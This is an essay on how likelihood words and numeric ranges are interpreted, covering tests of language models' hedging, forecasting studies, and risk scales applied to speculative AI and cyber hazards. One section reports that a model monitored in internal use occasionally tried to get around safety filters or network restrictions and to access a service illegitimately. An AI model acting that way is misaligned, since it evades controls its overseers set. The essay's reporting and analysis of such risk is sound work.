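| Mistral 7B | 8 | 3.1 | 27.0 |

Four of the 19 models, all small, did worse than they would have by answering 50 every time. But their answers weren't necessarily random. The researchers shuffled each model's final numbers among its starting numbers 5,000 times to see how often chance would produce an error as low as the real one. Only Mistral 7B's result was compatible with chance by every standard they used, and Llama 3 8B's was borderline.

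Larger models usually did better than smaller ones from the same family. They could also be more consistent in their choice of words. GPT-5.4 produced nearly the same phrase each time it was given a particular number, while Gemma 4 8B produced about three different phrases in five attempts.

A low error means that a model is consistent with itself, but people may still misunderstand it. A model that wrote "unlikely" for 60% and read "unlikely" as 60% would have a perfect score and mislead almost every reader. The test also used the same model for both steps. If one model drafts a report and another summarises it, any difference in how they interpret the labels adds to the error.

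### How a model's own knowledge affects its reading

A model's reading of a word can also depend on whether the claim is true. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from June 2024, in which ChatGPT wrote headlines for two similar texts. Each text described a year-long study and called its conclusion "probable". In ChatGPT's headlines, scientists "conclude" that human activity is the main driver of climate change, while a study "suggests" a "possible" link between early vaccination and autism.

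The vaccine headline is closer to what is known about vaccines, but it misreports the text. This would be a serious fault in a summary of a risk assessment, because readers would think the assessors had given a lower probability than they did.

Belem and colleagues asked 94 people in the United States to interpret 14 expressions in sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets". Participants estimated the probability from the speaker's point of view, and nothing in the sentence helped them judge whether the claim was true. The researchers then gave ten models the same task and scored each answer by the share of people who had chosen the same number.

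Seven of the ten models scored higher than the average person. GPT-4 scored 24.4%, compared with 17.6% for a typical participant. But the scoring method makes this result more likely, because always giving the most popular answer earns the highest possible score (27.6%). The models' answers also varied much less than people's. Someone who asks a model what "unlikely" means will probably get a typical number, but repeating the question won't show how much readers disagree.

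The models did worse when the speaker's claim was a trivia fact or a false version of one. The six best models gave the same expression a number that was on average 7 points lower when the claim was false than when it was true, a much larger difference than among people. The gap for "possible" was 49.5 points. In another test with 400 science statements, nine of the ten models still gave significantly different numbers for true and false claims, with average gaps of 6 to 17 points.

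Base rates affect people's readings too, but Belem and colleagues explicitly asked what the speaker believed, and people mostly kept the speaker's belief separate from their own knowledge.

All ten models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. *The Curse of Knowledge in Language Models* (Yongsatianchot, 2026) tested GPT-5 on a task about someone with a false belief about where an object is. People who know the object's real location tend to let it influence their prediction of where that person will look. GPT-5 showed no such bias and gave a probability of nearly 100% to the answer that fitted the person's belief, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini reasoned less well. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that GPT-5 would read "possible" the same way in true and false claims. The round-trip and single-word tests can't show this either, because they contain no claims.

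### Whether the words match how often a model is right

If a model writes "likely" in 100 answers and 70 of them are correct, a reader who takes the word to mean 70% will trust those answers about the right amount. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, by Jinhao Duan and colleagues, tests whether human readings of such words can predict which of a model's answers are correct. The researchers compiled average human values for 115 expressions, including 0.655 for "likely" and 0.198 for "unlikely". They then told models to use such expressions when answering maths, science and medical questions, and scored each answer by the average value of its expressions.

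They judged the scores by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The human values did better in seven of eight combinations of a model and a set of questions. The exception was GPT-4o on school maths problems, where the AUROC was 0.41, so its wrong answers tended to contain more confident words than its correct ones.

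Duan and colleagues also fitted a separate table of values to each model, using its record of right and wrong answers. This raised GPT-4o's result on the maths problems to about 0.6. Its result on science questions reached 0.70, so the wrong answer still had the higher score in roughly three of ten pairs.

The fitted values for single words are less trustworthy. GPT-4o's table for science questions puts "very likely" at 0.355, far below the human value of 0.853, and "likely" at exactly 0. A value of 0 would mean that answers containing only "likely" were never correct. The table also gives "because" and "can" the same value as "very likely", which suggests that the method had too little data to separate many of the words. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, "not completely confident" has a value of 0.003 on medical questions and 0.760 on science questions.

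The method also pulls expressions with similar spelling towards the same value, which helps with rare variants of a phrase but handles opposites poorly. If it compares sequences of three letters, it treats "likely" and "unlikely" as similar, because they share four of their six distinct sequences.

Most of the models, which also included Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, were well behind the best available when the paper appeared in 2026. The prompt told the models to sound natural and use uncertainty expressions, which may also have affected the results. In one case, DeepSeek-V3.1 correctly said that looking into sunlight can trigger a sneeze, but added that it was "not completely confident".

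*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) compared three signs of confidence in 80 models: the probabilities a model assigns to the words it generates, the confidence it states as a number, and the hedging words in its answer. The hedging words were the best guide to whether the answer was correct.

AUROC only measures whether the scores rank correct answers above wrong ones. A model could get a perfect 1.0 by writing "very likely" in all its correct answers and "likely" in all its wrong ones. A reader who took "likely" to mean 70% would still be misled, because none of the answers labelled "likely" would be correct.

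### Whether a model uses a word consistently

A reader could in principle learn what a model means by each likelihood word, as one might learn that a colleague says "perhaps" when nearly certain. This works only if the model uses each word in much the same way across tasks. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for this consistency on 11 sets of questions.

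They measured a model's confidence in a sentence by asking the same question several more times and calculating the share of new answers that did not contradict the sentence. If two of ten new answers contradict it, the confidence is 80%. The value of a word such as "probably" is the model's average confidence in the sentences where it used that word.

For GPT-5, a word's value on one set of questions predicted the confidence of new sentences from the same set with an average error of 11 points. On a different set, the average error rose to 26 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average error rose only from 8 to 12 points, but its words also had very similar values. Within a set of questions, their standard deviation was about 8% of their average, so if the average was 90%, a typical word would lie about 7 points from it. A reader could then infer little about Gemini's confidence from its choice of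 word.

Liu and Cohan argue that a lack of variation in confidence doesn't explain the similar values, because confidence generally ranged from 0 to 1 within each task. That range doesn't fully rule out the explanation, since a few inconsistent sentences are enough to produce it even if the model is consistent on almost all the others.

Most models seemed to rank the words in a similar order across tasks, partly because the researchers counted the absence of a hedge as one of the "words". When they left it out, the rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though it hardly changed for one small model. So for most models, a reader can learn more from whether the model hedges than from whether it says "probably" or "perhaps".

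Better instructions may help models match their wording to their confidence. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) improved this match by up to 61% with prompts inspired by human self-awareness. But when Liu and Cohan tried a prompt of this kind on four models, the values of different words moved even closer together.

Another approach is to measure the model's confidence first and then look up a suitable phrase. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, matched levels of confidence to phrases using the average human readings from Vogel and colleagues' meta-analysis. The software already has a number when it picks the phrase, so it could print that number too.

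In a risk assessment, a likelihood label has to reflect the model's estimate of the event's probability, not how consistently the model gives that estimate. A model asked ten times for the chance of a data breach might answer "about 10%" every time. A label based on the consistency of those answers would be "almost certain", but the label for a 10% chance is "unlikely".

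## Errors that remain when every category has a numeric range

In 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the planned invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs about a 30% chance of success. In writing, they told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance", which he took to mean that the odds were favourable. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) opens with this story. Writing "30%" would have prevented the misunderstanding, but Kennedy and the Joint Chiefs might still have disagreed about what counted as success, such as toppling Castro's government or only holding a stretch of coast. The 30% could also have been a poor estimate.

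Three different errors can therefore separate a reader's number from the evidence:

- Translation error is the difference between the number a writer has in mind and the number a reader takes from the label.
- Definition error arises when two people rate different events, time spans or units of exposure.
- Judgement error is the difference between an assessor's own probability and the probability the evidence supports.

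Printing a numeric range beside a label directly affects only translation error, but it may affect the other errors indirectly. For example, an assessor choosing between 1–5% and 5–20% may stop to ask whether the percentages are per year or per decade, and the ranges themselves may influence the estimate.

### How the errors add up

If we measure an error as the log10 of a ratio, a factor of two is an error of 0.3 and a factor of ten is an error of 1. We can then add errors that would otherwise multiply. If the assessor's probability is twice what the evidence supports (0.3) and the reader's number is five times the assessor's (0.7), the reader's number is ten times too high (1.0).

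If the three errors are independent, their variances, which are the squares of their standard deviations, also add:

total = √(judgement² + definition² + translation²)

The two cases below are illustrations with invented figures. The routine hazard could be a burst pipe in an office building, for which insurers have long records. The speculative hazard is something that has never happened.

| Standard deviation (log10 units) | Routine hazard | Speculative hazard |
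|---|---|---|
| Judgement | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Definition | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Translation | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Total | 0.46 | 1.19 |
| Total without translation error | 0.22 | 1.12 |

Removing translation error halves the total error for the routine hazard, shrinking an error of one standard deviation from a factor of 2.9 to a factor of 1.7. For the speculative hazard, it shrinks only from a factor of 15 to a factor of 13. Translation error is the same size for both hazards, but it accounts for 76% of the variance for the routine hazard and 11% for the speculative one. Halving the judgement error for the speculative hazard would reduce the total far more, to 0.81, even if readers still misread the labels.

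A translation error of 0.4 is realistic for everyday labels. In Kucharski's quiz, the middle 80% of answers ran from 5% to 30% for "unlikely" and from 1% to 20% for "highly unlikely". If the answers follow a bell curve on the log scale, the standard deviations are about 0.3 and 0.5.

But a standard deviation measures only how much readers differ from one another, so it excludes any error they all share. If every reader takes "rare" to mean about 10% when the writer means 0.1%, the shared error is 2 on the log scale. With that error included, the total for the speculative hazard would be 2.33, and a printed range that removed all translation error would cut it to 1.12. So numeric ranges can be well worth printing for a speculative hazard if people badly misread the label.

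The errors may also be correlated. A correlation *r* between judgement and translation error adds 2 × *r* × judgement × translation to the variance. With *r* = 0.5, the speculative total is 1.35, so removing translation error reduces the total by more than it would if the errors were independent. With *r* = −0.5, the total is only 1.00, and removing translation error raises it to 1.12.

Removing translation error could easily make readers' numbers less accurate. Suppose the evidence supports a 1% chance, but an overconfident assessor believes 0.1% and writes "very unlikely". A reader who takes this to mean 2% has misunderstood the assessor but is off by only a factor of two. If the assessor writes "0.1%" instead, the reader understands the assessor correctly but is off by a factor of ten. In the speculative example, removing translation error makes readers' numbers worse whenever the correlation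 between it and the assessor's error is below −0.2. This is no reason to keep the vague word, because nobody can correct an assessor's mistake without knowing what the assessor thinks.

The arithmetic is only approximate for larger probabilities. A tenfold overestimate of 30% would be 300%, which is impossible.

### What a "30% chance of rain" refers to

In 2002, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues asked 750 people in public places in New York, Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" means. Their survey, published in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (2005), offered three interpretations: rain in 30% of the region, for 30% of the time, or on 30% of days like tomorrow. Forecasters mean something close to the last. When conditions are like today's, at least a trace of rain falls the next day in 3 out of 10 cases.

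About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose the forecasters' meaning, a percentage of days. Only a fifth to a third of people in the four European cities did, and the most common choice there was "30% of the time". The forecasters' meaning was also the most common choice for least appropriate in all four cities, and one person in Milan called it "most absurd". Some people explained the figure in their own words as meaning that 3 out of 10 meteorologists expected rain, and others said it described how much rain would fall.

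Everyone had the same number, 30%, so their disagreement wasn't translation error. Someone who takes it to mean rain for 30% of the time is sure that it will rain, while someone who takes it to mean rain on 30% of days gives rain a 30% chance. Their probabilities of any rain differ by a factor of 3.3, or 0.52 on the log scale, about as much as the definition error in the speculative example.

The multiple-choice question may exaggerate the confusion. "On 30% of the days like tomorrow" is an awkward phrase, and when people explained the forecast in their own words, they often repeated that there was a 3 in 10 chance of rain. An earlier American study gave 79 residents of Eugene, Oregon, most of them students, longer explanations to choose from. Only 3% chose the "time" meaning and 3% the "area" meaning.

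Even so, 39% of those residents thought the forecast gave the chance of rain at any one place, such as their own house, while 56% thought it gave the chance of rain somewhere in the forecast area. These two chances could differ greatly. If ten towns each had an independent 30% chance of rain, the chance of rain in at least one of them would be 97%.

The US National Weather Service defines the probability of rain as the chance at any given point in the forecast area, but a website for Sirmione, a town on Lake Garda, explained a 70% probability as 7 out of 10 chances of rain "somewhere in this region". When the Dutch weather institute explained the figure, it confused the forecasters' certainty with the number of regions that would get wet. Official explanations therefore sometimes add to the confusion. Experience also helps little, since people who had lived with such forecasts for more of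 their lives were only slightly more likely to choose the forecasters' meaning (a correlation of 0.2).

People can understand the numbers in a range but misunderstand what the percentages refer to. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a psychiatrist who told patients that Prozac, an antidepressant, gave them a "30–50% chance" of a sexual problem such as impotence. He meant that three to five out of every ten patients would have one, but many of his patients thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters. A lexicon could not have prevented this misunderstanding, because the patients already understood the numbers.

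People who disagree about what a probability means don't always act differently. Respondents to the survey also said how high the chance of rain had to be before they would take an umbrella on an hour's errand. The average was 56% among those who thought the forecast referred to days, 54% among those who thought of time and 51% among those who thought of the region. But an umbrella is easy to carry, and people may have learned from getting wet how high a chance of rain warrants one. A risk assessor who rates a hazard once can't learn that way, and guarding against the hazard takes more effort than carrying an umbrella.

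Gigerenzer and colleagues recommend stating the reference class, which is the set of cases a percentage refers to. For rain, that would be the occasions when meteorologists make the same prediction. This is harder for an event that would be the first of its kind, because there are no past cases to count. Probability can also be defined with a bet, a definition two researchers applied to weather forecasts in 1971. A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 3/10 is then indifferent between $3 for sure and $10 if it rains. A bet also works for a one-off event, but only if both sides can agree afterwards on who won, so the assessor still has to specify the event and the deadline.

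### What a range hides

Even a reader who accepts that "very unlikely" means 5–20% must guess where the assessor's estimate falls in that range. If every value in the range is equally plausible on the log scale and the reader picks the middle, the remaining error has a standard deviation of 0.17. In the routine example, the total standard deviation would then fall from 0.46 to 0.28 rather than to 0.22. Some readers also give numbers outside the range even when the range is printed in the sentence.

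A range covers much larger relative differences in probability when it starts at zero. The lowest category on the IPCC's scale covers 0–1%, as does "almost impossible", the lowest category on the European Food Safety Authority's scale (reproduced by Teigen). If a hazard would kill a million people, the expected number of deaths is 9,000 at a probability of 0.9% and 1 at a probability of one in a million, yet both probabilities belong in this category. A reader who takes "below 1%" to mean its midpoint, 0.5%, will be within a factor of two in the first case and 5,000 times too high in the second.

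A category with no lower limit, such as "below 1%", can also hide changes in risk. If new evidence raises an estimated probability from 0.01% to 0.9%, the estimate has increased 90-fold, but the entry in the risk register stays the same. A committee that reviews only risks whose category has changed will not discuss the increase.

The difficulty grows when an organisation has many such risks. Suppose a register lists 100 independent hazards, all rated "below 1%". The chance that at least one happens could be anywhere from almost zero to about 63% (1 − 0.99^100).

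An organisation can add lower categories, such as 0.1–1% and 0.01–0.1%, or ask for the number itself. Either would reduce translation error, but readers would get better information only if assessors can tell a 0.5% risk from a 0.05% one. Otherwise, the assessments would be more precise than the evidence supports.

### How much accuracy forecasters lose by rounding

Friedman and colleagues tested how finely people can distinguish probabilities, using 888,328 forecasts from tournaments held between 2011 and 2015. The 1,832 participants gave numerical probabilities for 380 questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The researchers then rounded each forecast to the midpoint of its category on a coarser scale and calculated how much this reduced accuracy.

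They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 60% forecast scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if the event happens and 0.6² = 0.36 if it doesn't. The table shows how much rounding raised the score on the average question, with the figure for the median question in brackets.

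| Scale | Untrained people working alone | Trained people working in groups | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven US intelligence labels | 0.5% (0.6%) | 0.8% (0.9%) | 6.1% (1.7%) |
| Seven equal ranges | 0.5% (0.2%) | 3.3% (2.4%) | 40.4% (10.2%) |
| Three equal ranges | 5.9% (3.6%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 236.1% (54.7%) |
| Two equal ranges | 15.0% (9.9%) | 48.6% (30.1%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

Superforecasters were the top 2% of performers each year. Their average percentage increases look large partly because their scores started so low. A rise of 0.01 is a 100% increase from a score of 0.01, but a 5% increase from 0.20. Very low starting scores affect the medians less.

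Where the borders fall matters, as well as how many categories there are. Of the two seven-category scales, the one with equal ranges groups everything from 0 to 14% together, while the American list has a separate label for the lowest 5%. Superforecasters lost far less accuracy with the American list.

For everyone else, the American labels reduced accuracy by less than 1%. Friedman and colleagues correctly conclude that even these labels consistently reduce accuracy, but the loss is small for most people. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, found that less than an hour of training improved forecasters' Brier scores by 6 to 11% in tournaments from the same series. An organisation whose assessors resemble the ordinary forecasters would therefore gain more accuracy from an hour's training than from replacing its seven labels with exact numbers.

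One objection to the case for precision is that the loss from rounding depends on the forecaster's skill, and rounding can even help. On a scale with three equal ranges, a 98% forecast becomes 83%. If the event happens, rounding raises the score (lower is better) from 0.0004 to 0.028, making it about 70 times worse. If the event doesn't happen, the score improves from 0.96 to 0.69. Over many such forecasts, rounding improves the average score if fewer than about 91% of the events happen. The coarse scale therefore helps people who say "98%" too readily, but gives much worse scores to those who say it only when it is justified.

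When Friedman and colleagues rounded forecasts of 0 to 14% using seven equal ranges, superforecasters' scores worsened by 32% on the median question, while scores for participants as a whole improved by 0.5%. The improvement was 7.5% under a logarithmic scoring rule, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. Friedman's statement to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events is therefore true mainly of the best forecasters.

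Friedman and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of categories each person could use without a detectable loss of accuracy. The average for superforecasters was 11.3. Their regression implies fewer than four for a typical participant outside that group, although this may be too low because small losses are hard to detect in people who made few forecasts. Education and mathematical skill made little difference once the researchers accounted for accuracy. People with training or teammates could use more categories, so this skill can be improved.

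These findings do not show how finely people can judge a speculative hazard. The participants forecast events 76 days away on average, and the researchers could find out who was skilled only because every question had a definite answer by the end of the study.

The Brier score is also a poor measure of errors in very small probabilities. On average, an error in a probability adds its square to the score. If the true chance is 0.1%, a forecast of 0.5% adds 0.004², or 0.000016. A forecast of 50.4% for an event with a 50% chance adds the same amount, although the first forecast is five times the true chance and the second is almost right. A commenter in the forum discussion *Precision of sets of forecasts* points out that whether rounding is a good test of precision depends on the scoring rule.

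### How the categories can change the answer

The categories on a form can also affect what an assessor believes. In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) report five studies of partition dependence, which means that people's probabilities tend to depend on how the possibilities are divided up. They suggest that people start by giving every listed possibility an equal chance (50% each for two possibilities, 10% each for ten), then adjust too little for what they know.

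The wording of a question alone can change the starting point. "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" suggests two possibilities, yes and no. "Will the hottest day next week be Sunday?" suggests seven, although both questions are about the same event. In a 2003 experiment, people read part of a recommendation letter and estimated the chance that the candidate would succeed in a job application. The median answer was 40% when the wording suggested two possibilities and 23% when it suggested more.

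That experiment had only 73 participants. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated it and three others from the same article with 603 Americans. They found the effect again, but weaker, in the job-application task and most of the other questions. They found no consistent evidence that the effect changed which of two gambles people chose.

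In a simple model, a person's answer is a weighted average of their own belief and an equal split across the categories. Suppose a panel member has to divide 100 points among ranges for the annual probability of a hazard, and would privately put 50 points on "below 1%". The member gives this belief a weight of 0.7 and the equal split a weight of 0.3.

| Ranges on the form | Equal share for "below 1%" | Points the member gives to "below 1%" |
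|---|---|---|
| Below 1%, 1–10%, 10–50%, above 50% | 25 | 42.5 |
| Below 0.01%, 0.01–0.1%, 0.1–1%, 1–10%, above 10% | 60 | 53 |

The second form divides "below 1%" into three categories, so an equal split across its five categories puts three-fifths of the total below 1%. The member has the same evidence for both forms, but someone reading only the results would conclude from the first that a risk below 1% was less likely than not, and from the second that it was more likely than not.

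Risk matrices usually ask for a single category instead of points, so Fox and Clemen's results don't apply directly. A similar effect could still occur if assessors treat the middle row as the normal answer. They would then give the same hazard a higher probability on a scale whose middle row is 20–50% than on one whose middle row is 1–5%. This may have affected the breast cancer patients who had to choose a frequency for "rare", since the highest answer available was 1 in 100.

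Knowledge weakens partition dependence but doesn't eliminate it. Fox and Clemen found less of it in people who knew more about the subject, but still found it in leading experts on decision analysis. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, which sets out a mathematical model of how people judge probabilities, also predicts a stronger pull towards equal shares when people know less. The choice of categories should therefore matter most for speculative hazards, where numeric ranges also reduce the total error least.

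Letting people express doubt by giving a range doesn't solve this either. In the two studies in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, people gave a lower and an upper probability, and their answers still depended on how the possibilities were divided into categories. A safer approach is to ask assessors for their own number before they see the categories, or to give half of them a different set of categories and compare the results.

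Most experiments on printed numeric ranges tested readers, so they don't show how much the ranges change assessors' answers in practice. Friedman and colleagues studied forecasters, but all of them gave numbers, which the researchers later rounded. Dhami and Mandel, in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, report that people who use official lexicons don't use the terms as the rules require, but this doesn't show whether they would do better or worse without the ranges. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, noted that researchers had rarely tested the related claim that overly precise probabilities bias analysts and decision makers.

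To test this directly, researchers could give assessors the same evidence about events whose outcomes will soon be known, and randomly assign them to choose from labels alone or from labels with numeric ranges. They would then ask both groups for an exact probability. If the groups gave the same probabilities but chose different labels, the ranges would have changed only how they used the words. If the probabilities differed, the ranges would have changed their judgement, and researchers could compare the probabilities with the outcomes to see whether it had improved.

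## Rating speculative AI risks on scales with numeric ranges

In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic released a language model called Claude Opus 5. The model's *System Card* (2026), a report on its abilities and safety tests, rates its alignment risk "very low". This is the risk that the company's models act against their developers' intentions in ways that substantially enable "significantly harmful outcomes". The section that explains the rating doesn't give a probability for "very low" or a time span, or say how much harm is significant.

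Readers have to fill these gaps themselves. In Kucharski's quiz, at least half of the respondents put "highly unlikely" at 5% or more. People who read "very low" the same way and picture a disaster that kills thousands will conclude that Anthropic sees at least a 5% chance of one. Someone else may picture a company losing a day's work because a model deleted its files, and think that even 5% sounds low for a widely used product.

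Anthropic's label has hardly changed over a year, although the company says the risk has grown. In a review of Claude Opus 4 covering the summer of 2025, Anthropic (2025) called the risk of misaligned autonomous actions "very low, but not completely negligible". It rated the risk of sabotage by a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, "very low but not negligible". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 again rates alignment risk "very low", though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Anthropic also says the risk for Opus 5 is higher than for models released before Claude Mythos Preview. These comparisons give only the direction of the change, so the risk could have risen by a tenth or tenfold. The documents also describe the harm in slightly different words, so the ratings may not all refer to the same event.

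The difference between neighbouring labels is just as hard to interpret. On 25 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected its system card for two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The summary had described their alignment risk as "low", while the detailed section said "very low". Anyone who read only the summary couldn't tell whether it had overstated the risk by a factor of 2 or 100.

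Anthropic uses "low but still not negligible" for the risk that Opus 5 contributes to a catastrophe with known types of chemical or biological weapons, once its safeguards are in place. "Not negligible" means the risk shouldn't be rounded down to zero, but what counts as negligible depends on the harm. Most people would ignore a one-in-a-million chance of a spoiled picnic, but the same chance of killing a billion people amounts to 1,000 expected deaths.

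Anthropic does publish numbers about the model's behaviour. When it monitored its own staff's use of Opus 5, it found occasional attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately. These occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses. A million responses could still include almost 100 such attempts, but Anthropic doesn't consider them a significant risk, because the model was trying to finish the user's task. To turn this figure into a probability of serious harm, someone would have to estimate how often a model will try something worse and how often it will succeed.

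Anthropic bases much of the rating on a comparison with Fable 5. It argues that Opus 5 is no more capable overall and shows no more worrying tendencies, so the risk is no higher than in its earlier assessments. This is reasonable, but any mistake in those assessments carries over to the rating of Opus 5.

Outsiders can check such an argument even if the conclusion has no number. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reviewed a draft of the 2025 report on Opus 4. But a reviewer could agree that a risk is "very low" while believing it is ten times as high as the company believes.

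### A government forecast with an official scale

The UK National Cyber Security Centre's May 2025 assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, opens with the British intelligence yardstick. One of its forecasts is that the development of fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks is "unlikely to 2027", which means a probability of about 25–35% on the yardstick.

This forecast has a numeric range and a deadline, but people could still disagree about both the deadline and the event. "To 2027" could mean until the start or the end of that year, about 20 or 32 months after publication. If the risk is the same every month, a 30% chance by the end of 2027 means a 20% chance by the start (1 − 0.7^(20/32)), which is "highly unlikely" on the yardstick.

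The NCSC also expects that skilled attackers will have to "remain in the loop", but it doesn't specify how small their role must be before an attack counts as fully automated. For example, it doesn't say whether an attack would count if a person chose the target and left everything else to software.

Other forecasts are conditional. The NCSC sees a "realistic possibility", about 40% to just under 50%, that critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if security measures lag behind or don't change. Suppose the chance is 45% if that condition holds and 10% if it doesn't, and the condition has a 60% chance of holding. The overall chance is then 0.6 × 45% + 0.4 × 10% = 31%, which is "unlikely". A reader who remembers the label but forgets the condition will think the risk is between 40% and 50% instead of 31%.

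Numeric ranges let readers check whether two forecasts are consistent. The NCSC gives universal access to AI for cyber defence by 2027 a "remote chance", which means up to about 5%. It also concludes that there will "almost certainly" be a divide between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and systems that don't. If there is at most a 5% chance that everyone has access, there is at least a 95% chance that someone doesn't, which is the range for "almost certain".

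The NCSC's six key judgements contain seven likelihood labels, five of which are "almost certainly". The evidence for these five forecasts may be strong, but some of the events are so broad that they could hardly fail to happen, such as insufficient cyber security increasing the opportunities to misuse AI. An organisation can build a good record with forecasts like this even if it is poor at predicting events that could go either way.

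### A scale in powers of ten

The British yardstick has only one label for probabilities below about 10%, so a 4% risk and a one-in-a-million risk get the same label. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) propose a method that divides low probabilities much more finely. They adapted it from probabilistic risk assessment, in which engineers estimate the risk of an accident, such as damage to a reactor core, from the sequences of events that could lead to it. They criticise the risk policies of AI developers, including Anthropic's, for sorting risks into broad categories without numerical thresholds, which leaves the categories open to loose interpretation.

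The scale has nine likelihood levels, most of which cover a factor of ten. Assessors also rate the severity of the harm on six levels, from at least one death to at least 500 million. A risk matrix then converts the two ratings into a risk level from 0 to 9.

Wisakanto and colleagues list familiar events beside each likelihood level to help assessors choose between levels. The table below gives one example per level, with its actual probability where we can calculate it with simple arithmetic. The card examples assume a five-card hand.

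| Level | Range | Example in the paper | Actual probability | Correct level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LL-8 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 1 | Rolling a six | 1 in 6 | LL-8 |
| LL-7 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | Seven heads in a row | 1 in 128 | LL-6 |
| LL-6 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | A double six three times in a row | 1 in 46,656 | LL-4 |
| LL-5 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | A straight flush | 1 in 72,193 | LL-4 |
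| LL-4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Four of a kind | 1 in 4,165 | LL-5 |
| LL-3 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | A royal flush | 1 in 649,740 | LL-3 |
| LL-2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | Twenty heads in a row | 1 in 1,048,576 | LL-2 |
| LL-1 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | A dinosaur-killing asteroid in a given year | no exact figure | – |
| LL-0 | below 1 in 1 trillion | A perpetual motion machine | impossible | LL-0 |

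Four of the seven examples with dice, coins or cards are in the wrong row. The method tells assessors to compare a hazard with the examples as well as to use the ranges, so two assessors who agree that a disaster is about as likely as a straight flush could choose different levels. One might follow the example and choose LL-5, while the other works out the odds and chooses LL-4. Translation error can therefore occur even when every level has a numeric range, although correcting the examples would remove this source of it.

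The scale also has a gap between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion. An assessor who gives a global catastrophe a one-in-a-billion chance has to choose between LL-1, which produces a risk level of 6 out of 9, and LL-0, which produces 0.

At the other end, LL-8 covers 10% to 100%, a range for which the British yardstick has six labels. Every NCSC forecast except the "remote chance" would be rated LL-8. Such a wide range makes sense for catastrophes, since even a 10% chance of one calls for action, but it makes the scale less suitable for ordinary forecasts, such as whether attackers will have a certain capability by 2027.

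Seven of the nine levels lie below 1%, so assessors who favour the middle of a scale will choose levels near LL-4, whose upper limit is 1 in 10,000. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that categories and examples chosen in advance may anchor assessors.

### One hazard, two assessors

Suppose two assessors, A and B, use this method to rate the risk that attackers will use an AI model to break into a power grid's control systems and cause a blackout that kills at least 700 people. The hazard resembles some of the paper's examples, but all the probabilities below are invented.

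Assessors begin by defining the event. The third severity level, "severe", starts at 700 deaths or $7 billion in damage. A blackout could easily cost $7 billion without killing 700 people, so an assessor who thinks about money will rate a more probable event than one who thinks about deaths. Assessors also have to decide whether to count an attack that would have succeeded without the model. If one assessor counts only attacks that depended on the model, and another counts every attack in which someone used it, the second will give a higher number even if both expect the same attacks.

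Some of the severity thresholds need correcting before anyone can use them to settle such questions. The fourth level starts at 12 million people unemployed for a year or more, but the fifth, which should be worse, starts at 15,000, presumably because of a misprint.

Wisakanto and colleagues tell assessors to choose one time span, such as one year or five, for the whole assessment and to estimate the chance of the harm within it. But in the note above their likelihood table, they explain the percentages as chances "per attempt". If each attack has a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing a disaster, the rating per attempt is LL-5. If attackers make 50 independent attempts in five years, the chance of at least one disaster is about 2.5%, and the rating for the whole period is LL-7.

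The assessors must also agree on which models to include. The method lets them choose anything from a single version to a whole product line and its expected successors. A later model may be much more useful to attackers, so this choice could easily affect the rating more than any evidence about the current model.

Suppose A and B settle all of this by agreeing to count deaths, include every attack in which someone used the model or one of its successors, and look five years ahead. They then break the hazard into steps and estimate the chance of each, assuming that the earlier steps have happened.

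| Step | A | B | B's estimate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model can greatly help people break into grid controls | 50% | 80% | 1.6 |
| Skilled attackers try to use it for this | 10% | 40% | 4 |
| They get past its safeguards | 30% | 88% | 2.9 |
| They cause a long regional blackout | 2% | 10% | 5 |
| The blackout kills at least 700 people | 10% | 20% | 2 |
| The whole chain | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 180 | 188 |

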